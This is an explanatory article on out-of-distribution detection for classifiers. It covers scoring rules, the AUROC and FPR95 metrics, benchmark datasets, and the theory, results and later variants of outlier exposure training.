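# Outlier exposure and the fair comparison of out-of-distribution detectors

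## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. Related fields study much the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces ideas shared by several lines of research that developed separately.

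Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) describe a typical failure in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They showed a picture of a house number to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles, so every available answer was wrong, but the network still put 99% of its probability on one of them. For a photograph from CIFAR-10, the figure was 100%, so the two percentages alone gave almost no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

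In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution the classifier was trained to handle, here photographs of the ten classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from outside it. For classifiers, the boundary usually depends on the labels. A blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID for a network trained to recognize dogs, because "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers use the term covariate shift for a change in how inputs look but not in what they are. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, also gives a more general definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none.

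A detector needs a scoring rule and a threshold. The scoring rule turns what the classifier computes about an input into a single number, S(x), that measures how unfamiliar the input is. The detector flags the input if S(x) reaches the threshold λ and otherwise accepts the classifier's answer. Engineers can set λ without any outliers by scoring a batch of in-distribution data and choosing λ so that, say, 95% of it passes. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%. How many outliers the detector misses depends on both the scoring rule and the outliers.

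### Three scores from the classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three common scoring rules need nothing beyond these numbers. With signs chosen so that a higher score means a less familiar input, they are:

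- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ
- Maximum logit: S(x) = −maxᵢ zᵢ
- Energy: S(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

MSP is the oldest of the three. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They argued that the top probability is still useful for detection because it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even when both are high.

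An invented classifier with three classes (cat, dog, truck) makes it easier to see where the rules part ways.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP score | Maximum logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 9, 4, 2 | −0.992 | −9.00 | −9.01 |
| Photo of a cat that could pass for a dog | 8, 7.8, 1 | −0.550 | −8.00 | −8.60 |
| House number | 5, 0, −2 | −0.992 | −5.00 | −5.01 |

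For the clear cat, the exponentials of 9, 4 and 2 add up to about 8,165. The cat class contributes 8,103 of that, so its softmax probability is 99.2%. The energy is the negative logarithm of the sum, −9.01. The house number's logits are each 4 lower than the cat's. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the two inputs get exactly the same probabilities and the same MSP score. Maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, and both rank the house number as the least familiar of the three inputs.

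Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their real example. The house number had an energy of −7.11 and the CIFAR-10 photograph −11.19, although their softmax scores were almost the same. They also showed why this happens. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

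The middle row of the table shows a different weakness of MSP. The ambiguous cat is an ordinary ID photograph, yet it gets the most anomalous MSP score of the three inputs because two similar classes split the probability between them. This seldom matters much with ten well-separated classes, but it matters a good deal with a thousand, many of them closely related. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The change raised AUROC, the main measure of detection quality (explained below), by 0.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by almost ten points for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene.

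### Scores from inside the network, and methods that retrain it

Other rules use the activations of an earlier layer, the numbers that the network computes on its way to the logits. Three of them recur in comparisons:

- Nearest neighbours (KNN), from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training image, measured between their activations in the second-to-last layer.
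- ReAct, from Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, caps unusually large activations in that layer and then computes an ordinary score, by default the energy.
- ASH, from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sets most of a late layer's activations to zero, often 90% of them, and adjusts the rest before scoring.

All six rules are post-hoc methods, which means they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. Post-hoc methods take little compute to try, and they are easy to compare because several rules can run on the same network, so any difference in the results comes from the rule.

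Training methods change the network. Some use only ID data, for instance with a different loss function. Others add a separate set of outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced outlier exposure, a method of this second kind that trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A retrained network still needs a scoring rule, and the outlier exposure experiments on classifiers mostly used plain MSP. So a method's name in a results table can refer to a scoring rule, a training method, or some combination of the two.

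### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID examples and a set of test outliers and check how well the scores separate them. Suppose a detector gives these unfamiliarity scores to ten inputs:

- ID examples: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8
- Test outliers: 5, 6, 7, 9, 10

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ID example. Five outliers and five ID examples make 25 pairs. The outliers at 9 and 10 score higher than all five ID examples, and those at 5, 6 and 7 each score higher than four, all except the one at 8. The outlier therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 88%. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC is so popular partly because it doesn't require a threshold.

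FPR95 does fix a threshold. It is the false positive rate, the share of negatives that the detector wrongly calls positive, at the point where it catches 95% of the positives. With five examples in a class, catching 95% means catching all five. But somebody has to decide which class is the positive one, and the answer changes the number:

- If outliers are positive, the threshold must come down to 5 to catch them all. One ID example in five, the one at 8, then raises a false alarm. FPR95 is 20%.
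- If ID examples are positive, the threshold must sit just above 8 to let them all through. Three outliers in five, at 5, 6 and 7, then pass as familiar. FPR95 is 60%.

Both figures come from the same ten scores from the same detector. The first is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches nearly every outlier. The second is the share of outliers missed when nearly all ordinary inputs pass, which is closer to how a deployed detector behaves if its owners set the threshold on ID data. AUROC is 88% either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

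Published papers use both versions. Hendrycks and colleagues treated outliers as positive in the outlier exposure experiments, while Liu and colleagues treated ID data as positive, as did the KNN and ASH papers. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first release, Yang, Wang and colleagues made ID data the positive class, but version 1.5 switched to outliers. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers on each side that cite one another and change convention without noting the change. Both versions were still in use in May 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defined FPR95 as the share of outliers that pass for ID data, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) defined it as the share of ID data mistaken for outliers. Readers therefore need to check both definitions before comparing FPR95 figures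 from two papers.

Even under a single convention, AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently, because FPR95 measures performance at one strict threshold while AUROC covers all thresholds. When Liu and colleagues tested their unmodified CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

### The datasets, and near and far outliers

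Most experiments draw on a small stock of public image collections. The right-hand column gives their roles in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Dataset | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels, ten classes | ID data; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same number and format, 100 other classes | ID data; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of 64×64 pixels, 200 classes taken from ImageNet | Near-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
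| SVHN | House numbers, 32×32 pixels | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| Places365 | Photographs of 365 kinds of scene | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| Textures | 5,640 images of surface patterns | Far-OOD for the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-1K |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs, 1,000 classes | ID data for large-scale tests |

Near-OOD outliers closely resemble the ID data and are meant to be hard to detect, while far-OOD outliers resemble it little. CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD test for a CIFAR-10 classifier because both datasets show everyday objects in the same format, and some of their classes are very similar. For example, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, and CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class that the detector is supposed to flag as unknown. Images of house numbers are far-OOD because they differ from the CIFAR photographs in subject and general appearance, which gives a detector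 more differences to use.

The division between near-OOD and far-OOD data is partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues based it on image content for the CIFAR sets. For ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes leave few obviously remote subjects, they based it on which test sets were difficult for existing detectors. Near-OOD sets are not always harder than far-OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MSP scored a higher AUROC on their near-OOD sets (80.3%) than on their far-OOD sets (77.8%). They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the ID classes. Otherwise, a detector would be penalized for correctly treating those images as ID.

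People choosing a detector usually start from a ranking, but rankings do not carry over well from one dataset to another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ASH had the best AUROC of any post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K, for both near- and far-OOD data. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, however, it scored almost 13 points below plain MSP, the baseline from 2016.

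## What outlier exposure trains a model to do

In outlier exposure (OE), the network trains on the usual labelled ID examples and on auxiliary outliers, which need no labels. It learns to classify ID examples and to give every class the same probability on outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote this as a sum of two losses. Let fₖ(x) be the softmax probability that the network gives to class k, out of K classes. Training minimizes

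average over ID examples of [−log f_y(x)] + λ × average over auxiliary outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x)]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where y is the correct class. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the K classes and the network's output. It is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. It is unrelated to the detection threshold, which is often also written λ in the literature.

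### One training step

If the ID data are CIFAR-10, for example, a training step can use 128 labelled photographs and 256 outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues used these batch sizes in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which built on the original code.

1. The network computes ten probabilities for each of the 384 images.
2. The program averages the classification loss over the 128 photographs and the uniform loss over the 256 outliers, multiplies the second average by λ and adds the two.
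3. It works out how each weight in the network affects the total, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

An outlier might be a picture of a guitar that the network classifies as a truck with 91% probability, with 1% for each of the other nine classes. Its uniform loss is 4.15, and the minimum is log 10, or 2.30. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is fₖ − 1/K, which is 0.81 for truck and −0.09 for every other class. A gradient descent step therefore lowers the truck logit and raises the other nine. An ID photograph of a truck in the same batch raises the truck logit. Because both images pass through the same weights, the network has to learn features that separate them, and those features also affect its output on images in neither collection.

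For vision, Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and mostly fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten epochs (passes through the ID training data). For text, they used λ = 1.0 and two epochs. They chose values of λ that hardly affected classification accuracy, using validation outliers they made themselves, such as random noise and ID photographs with their 16 patches shuffled. Training from scratch with outliers worked better than fine-tuning but took longer. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 6.2% with training from scratch and 9.5% with fine-tuning.

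They also required the auxiliary outliers to be disjoint from the test outliers. For the classifiers of CIFAR images and house numbers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, and removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For larger photographs, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the images in ImageNet-1K. Even without shared images, the auxiliary and test outliers can still overlap in other ways, such as by sharing classes.

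### The ideal solution

What would a perfectly trained network do under this loss? Suppose that it can output any probabilities at any point x and has unlimited data. Write p_in(x) for the density of ID data at x, p_out(x) for the density of auxiliary outliers, and p(k|x) for the true probability that an ID example at x belongs to class k. The point x then contributes this much to the loss:

−p_in(x) Σₖ p(k|x) log fₖ(x) − λp_out(x) Σₖ (1/K) log fₖ(x)

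Both sums contain log fₖ(x), so they combine into −Σₖ wₖ log fₖ(x), with

wₖ = p_in(x)p(k|x) + λp_out(x)/K

The probabilities must add up to one. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when each fₖ(x) is proportional to its weight wₖ. (A Lagrange multiplier gives the condition that wₖ/fₖ is the same for every class.) The weights add up to p_in(x) + λp_out(x), and dividing by this total gives the ideal output:

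f_y(x) = [p_in(x)p(y|x) + λp_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λp_out(x)]

The result is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. For K = 10, λ = 0.5 and an input whose most likely class has a true probability of 0.9, the ideal confidence depends on the two densities as follows:

| p_in : p_out at x | Ideal top probability |
|---|---|
| ID data only | 0.90 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.81 |
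| 1 : 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 : 10 | 0.23 |
| Auxiliary outliers only | 0.10 |

In the second row, for example, the numerator is 4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1/10 = 3.65 and the denominator is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the density of outliers. With λ = 1, the confidence in that row would be 0.74.

Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. No training examples come from these regions, so the network's outputs there don't affect the loss. Many test outliers may lie in such regions, because no collection of images covers everything a camera might record. Whether the detector identifies them depends on how the network generalizes from its training examples. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space.

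*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with points on a plane. The ID data form three clusters, and the auxiliary outliers come from clusters elsewhere. A network trained with 10 outlier clusters detected outliers near those clusters but missed outliers in other parts of the plane. Training with 1,000 clusters let it detect outliers across much more of the plane.

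*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on the expected loss on ID data and test outliers. Under certain smoothness assumptions, this loss is at most the best achievable loss on ID data and auxiliary outliers, plus a term proportional to the distance between auxiliary and test outliers, plus terms that shrink as the sample sizes grow. The distance used is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount the auxiliary outliers would have to move to turn into the test outliers. A large distance weakens the guarantee, but the detector may still do well.

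### Two quantities in one score

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the same ideal solution and rewrote it in a form that separates two quantities. Let

r(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λp_out(x)]

If λ equals the ratio of outliers to ID examples in the incoming data, r(x) is the probability that x is ID. The top probability of an ideal exposed classifier is then

r(x) × [maxₖ p(k|x) − 1/K] + 1/K

MSP after outlier exposure thus depends on both how much more the input looks like the ID data than like the auxiliary outliers and how clear its class is. An input must do well on both to count as familiar. With ten classes, an unmistakably ID photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog gets an MSP of 0.50. A photograph that has one clear class with probability 0.9 gets 0.63 even where ID data and outliers are equally dense, so it ranks as more familiar.

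An extreme hypothetical example from the same paper is a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is always the same, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is equal probability for every country. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for the auxiliary outliers, which are poker chips. MSP therefore cannot distinguish that side of a coin from a poker chip, although a network trained to separate coins from poker chips would do so easily.

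Such a network is a binary discriminator that estimates only r(x). If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers, r(x) is the best possible score, and adding class clarity only distorts it. Class clarity can help when the test outliers are different, because it doesn't depend on the choice of auxiliary outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as ID data and OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, as auxiliary outliers. The table gives some of their FPR95 figures, which are the percentage of outliers accepted as ID when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

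| Detector | Average of seven test sets | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed classifier, MSP | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Separate binary discriminator | 23.5 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 |
| Classifier and discriminator in one network, scores multiplied | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 |

The discriminator detected more house numbers than outlier exposure did, but on CIFAR-100 it did much worse than a classifier trained without outliers. CIFAR-100 pictures look more like CIFAR-10 than like shrunken OpenImages photographs, which may be why r(x) was a weak signal there. Outlier exposure avoided this failure because its score also uses how clearly an image belongs to one class, but it improved on the unexposed classifier by only about six points.

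Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several methods in the same way and found only small differences between them. Across five combinations of ID data and auxiliary outliers, the unexposed classifier averaged an FPR95 of 60.8%. Outlier exposure averaged 19.5%, an extra output class for outliers 19.3%, and the combined network in the last row of the table 18.4%. No method was best in all five. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from training on outliers at all, and less from the particular loss.

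### The results of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues compared MSP before and after fine-tuning, averaging over several sets of test outliers and ten runs. The figures below are false-alarm rates, in percent, at thresholds that catch 95% of image outliers and 90% of text outliers.

| ID data | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
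| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text, by topic) | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC (questions, by type) | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| SST (film reviews, by sentiment) | 74.9 | 27.3 |

For the three text classifiers, the auxiliary outliers were sentences from Wikipedia, and the test outliers included restaurant reviews, emails and image captions.

Results varied widely across test sets. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 consisted of random noise or computer-generated blobs, on which the exposed classifier's false-alarm rate was below 1%. On the other five, exposure still reduced the average rate from 40.3% to 14.9%. Outliers that resembled the training data were harder to detect. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%,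 and AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. The Places365 classifier's FPR95 on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene did not improve, going from 87.3% to 87.5%.

The method also worked on models that don't classify. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is, was trained on CIFAR-10 but assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Using its estimates to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC of 15.8%, far below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the uniform loss with one that requires outliers to be less probable than ID images by a set margin, and AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%.

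The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset has since been withdrawn by its creators because it contained offensive pictures, and newer experiments mostly use other auxiliary outliers.

### Which auxiliary outliers work

The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity in the original experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of classes from CIFAR-100 and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR depends on how rare outliers are. These tests had one outlier for every five ID examples, so guessing would score about 17%.

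| CIFAR-100 classes used as auxiliary outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Going beyond 50 classes brought almost no further improvement. More classes usually also means more images, so this experiment alone can't separate the two explanations, but two other findings help to. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images down to 50,000 images hardly hurt detection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but in only ten classes, and it was nearly useless as a source of outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

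Yao and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason. A detector that works on a broad set of outliers also works on any narrower set inside it, but one that works on the narrower set often fails on the broad one. Adding new classes to the auxiliary outliers rules out some detectors that work only on the narrower set, which can lower the upper bound on the error for test outliers but never raise it. We can't tell from the bound how much a given addition will help, and in the CIFAR-100 experiment further additions soon stopped helping.

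Outlier exposure also worked better with realistic outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to in-distribution images, the classifier soon memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Synthetic images from a generative network were less effective than real ones.

The auxiliary outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers, but it helped if they resembled the ID data. Exposure to web pictures of ordinary scenes reduced the house number classifier's false-alarm rate on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID texts. Without this step, a network can lower its loss by using superficial differences in formatting, and learn little about unfamiliar content.

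Close outliers can't replace varied ones, though. In another test, Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were difficult for the network. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise.

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) found a limit to what a model learns from distant outliers. The study trained classifiers of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, holding back some types in each group as test outliers. The auxiliary outliers were web photographs, filtered to exclude anything related to the four subjects. With the threshold set to pass 95% of ID images, outlier exposure raised the bird classifier's detection rate for other subjects by 29.3 percentage points over MSP, but lowered its rate for unknown bird species by 1.0 point. The network's internal features may explain the difference. The auxiliary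 outliers surrounded the cars and aircraft, but many of the unknown birds lay close to the known birds or among them, where there were few auxiliary outliers.

### Later changes to the method

Most later versions change either the outliers used in training or the target output for them. Unless noted otherwise, the FPR95 figures below are the share of outliers missed when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

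**Energy margins.** The uniform loss depends only on the gaps between logits. Ten logits of 9 satisfy it as well as ten logits of 0, although the energies are −11.3 and −2.3. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the energy itself. Their method keeps the classification loss and adds

average over ID examples of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over auxiliary outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

Here E(x) is the energy, and m_in and m_out are chosen margins, with m_in lower than m_out. An ID example adds nothing to the loss if its energy is below m_in, and an outlier adds nothing if its energy is above m_out. With margins of −20 and −5, an ID example at −12 adds 8² = 64 to its average and an outlier at −9 adds 4² = 16. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applies the same loss to networks that process program code.

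Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal energy under this loss changes linearly with r(x), from m_out at r(x) = 0 to m_in at r(x) = 1. Ranking inputs by energy is then the same as ranking them by r(x), so an ideal energy detector is a binary discriminator and doesn't use how clearly an input belongs to one class. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the energy detector had an average FPR95 of 18.6%, compared with 15.2% for outlier exposure.

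**Mining hard outliers.** A random web picture is often so easy to recognize as an outlier that the network learns little from it. Mining methods select more informative outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe NTOM, which selects outliers at a desired level of difficulty and trains the network to put them in an extra class. ATOM does the same but also alters the outliers slightly to make them harder. POEM uses Thompson sampling. It repeatedly draws one plausible boundary between ID data and outliers, then picks examples that are informative for that boundary.

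Harder examples do not guarantee a better detector. Shen, Fang and colleagues report in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that POEM had an average FPR95 of 17.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for ordinary outlier exposure. On ImageNet-1K, the figures were 67.8% and 61.9%.

**Mixing ID data with outliers.** Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues proposed MixOE for their bird and aircraft problem. To cover the space between ID data and outliers, it blends an ID image with an outlier, or pastes part of one into the other, and mixes their targets in the same proportion. With ten classes, a blend of 70% dog photograph and 30% outlier has a target of 0.73 for dog and 0.03 for each other class. The model's confidence should therefore fall steadily as an image moves away from the ID data.

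Compared with MSP, the version that pastes images together caught a larger share of unknown types, by 4.3 points (birds) to 12.8 points (cars), while ordinary outlier exposure caught a smaller share on all four datasets. The image-pasting version's advantage did not carry over to OpenOOD v1.5. In *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), MixOE missed 51.5% of near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 on that benchmark, compared with 19.8% for ordinary outlier exposure and 48.2% for MSP without outlier exposure.

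**Extrapolating from outliers.** *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, a method that creates harder outliers from existing ones. DivOE takes a share of the outliers in each batch and changes their pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases the uniform loss. A limit on the total change keeps each image close to the original. The network then trains on the altered images with the uniform target, along with the outliers left unaltered. DAL, by Wang and colleagues, is similar but makes its changes to the network's internal features instead of pixels.

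Extrapolation can extend a limited collection of outliers, but only so far, because it starts from that collection. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, DivOE lowered FPR95 modestly, from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet-1K.

**Learned soft labels.** AOE replaces the uniform target with learned soft labels. Wan and colleagues argue that uniform labels erase useful information about which classes an outlier resembles. In their example, a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks is shown a school bus. The bus has more in common with a truck than with a cat, but the uniform target assigns one third to each class.

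AOE builds the target from the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which flattens the probabilities when T is above 1, and trains the network towards the flattened probabilities. If the logits for the school bus are 0, 0 and 4, the network gives truck a probability of 96%. With T = 4, the target for truck is 58%. The program learns T during training, within a range from 1 to 10, and doesn't use it at test time. A separate term in the loss pulls the flattened prediction towards uniform.

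When T is above 1, the target is flatter than the current prediction unless all classes already have equal probability. For an outlier far from any ID data, AOE therefore leads to the same end point as uniform labels, but in smaller steps. The theoretical argument for AOE is also incomplete. Wan and colleagues show that too much flattening can lower an upper bound on the separation between ID data and outliers, but this doesn't prove that the separation itself shrinks.

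The gains are consistent but mostly small. Wan and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs on OpenOOD v1.5 and report these FPR95 figures for the version that learns T and the network's weights together. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the classes in ImageNet-1K.

| ID data | Test outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 13.1 | 10.6 |
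| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | near-OOD | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | far-OOD | 35.2 | 33.1 |

Using a temperature may matter more than learning its value. With T fixed at 4.5, FPR95 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10 was 11.4%, which is within the variation between runs of the learned version.

**Separate feature subspaces.** RecOE, the method of Shen and colleagues, compares activations from the second-to-last layer instead of the classifier's outputs. It learns two subspaces of the activation space, each spanned by a small set of directions. One is meant to capture how ID examples vary, and the other how auxiliary outliers vary. To score an input, RecOE projects the input's activations onto each subspace and measures the squared distance between the activations and their projection, called the reconstruction error. The unfamiliarity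 score is the error in the ID subspace minus the error in the outlier subspace.

In a simplified case with two activations, the ID subspace is the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace is the vertical axis. An input at (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.6² = 0.36 in the ID subspace and 0.8² = 0.64 in the outlier subspace. Its score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so it counts as fairly familiar.

Training adds three losses to the ordinary classification loss. The first fits each subspace to its own data, the second penalizes any example that the opposite subspace reconstructs too well, and the third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The network's weights and the subspaces are learned together.

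RecOE improved on ordinary outlier exposure far more than the other changes did in the same comparison. FPR95 fell from 13.8% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 36.3% on ImageNet-1K, where AUROC rose from 81.6% to 91.1%. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from five test sets of textures and scenes, with no close outliers such as CIFAR-100, so it isn't comparable with AOE's results. On ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues tested near-OOD data separately, and RecOE missed 41.2% of it, compared with 63.3% for the next best method. RecOE missed 31.5% of far-OOD data, slightly more than the 27.9% that Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc method that uses no outliers, missed.

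The advantage also depended on the auxiliary outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers, RecOE still had a lower FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was worse (80.8% against 85.8%).

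## Other ways a detector learns about outliers

Information about outliers can raise a detector's score even if the detector never trained on an auxiliary dataset. Its developers may have tuned its settings on real outliers, or its pretraining data may have included classes that a benchmark treats as unknown.

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) groups detectors by the data they use. Some use only ID data, some add synthetic outliers or outliers unrelated to those in the test, and some use the test outliers themselves, with or without labels. The paper places outlier exposure among the methods that use unrelated outliers. It classes ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector as supervised, although neither retrains the classifier, because both use labelled samples of the test outliers to choose their settings.

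### Synthetic outliers made from ID data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained classifiers towards uniform predictions on outliers a year before outlier exposure was named. Their loss differs from the outlier exposure loss only by a constant, so it has the same gradients. With real outliers, the result depended heavily on which ones they used. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers raised its detection rate on house numbers from 13.7% to 99.8%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Its detection rate on Tiny ImageNet, which it had not trained on, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%.

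They therefore used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Normally the generator ends up imitating the ID data. Lee and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss that is low when the classifier gives the generated image equal probabilities for all classes. For a perfect image of a truck, the original term is low but the new one is high, because the classifier is confident about the image. For random noise, the original term may be high and the new one low. For images at the edge of the ID data, both terms are fairly low. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier.

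They wanted outliers near the edge because of an experiment with points on a plane. The classifier stayed overconfident in much of the space around the ID data when it was trained with 100 outliers scattered over a large square. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square around the ID data, it was confident only where the ID data lay, even when tested across the large square.

The GAN raised the detection rate on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, from 14.0% to 39.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 46.3% to 98.9% for house numbers. Lee and colleagues stress that this version trains only on ID data, but they report in an appendix that they tuned it using real outliers. They used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose among 21 weights for the uniform loss, two batch sizes and three learning rates, which makes 126 possible combinations.

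Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method without that help, using the published code at its default settings and testing one network against every set of outliers. Then they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network with outlier exposure. FPR95 here is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

| ID data | Measure | MSP | With GAN outliers | With GAN outliers, then outlier exposure |
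|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN made FPR95 worse and AUROC slightly better. Outlier exposure improved both by much more. The default settings may have held the GAN back, and tuning it on validation outliers unrelated to the tests would have given it a better chance, but the gap is large. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out larger photographs and text because this type of GAN could not generate them reliably.

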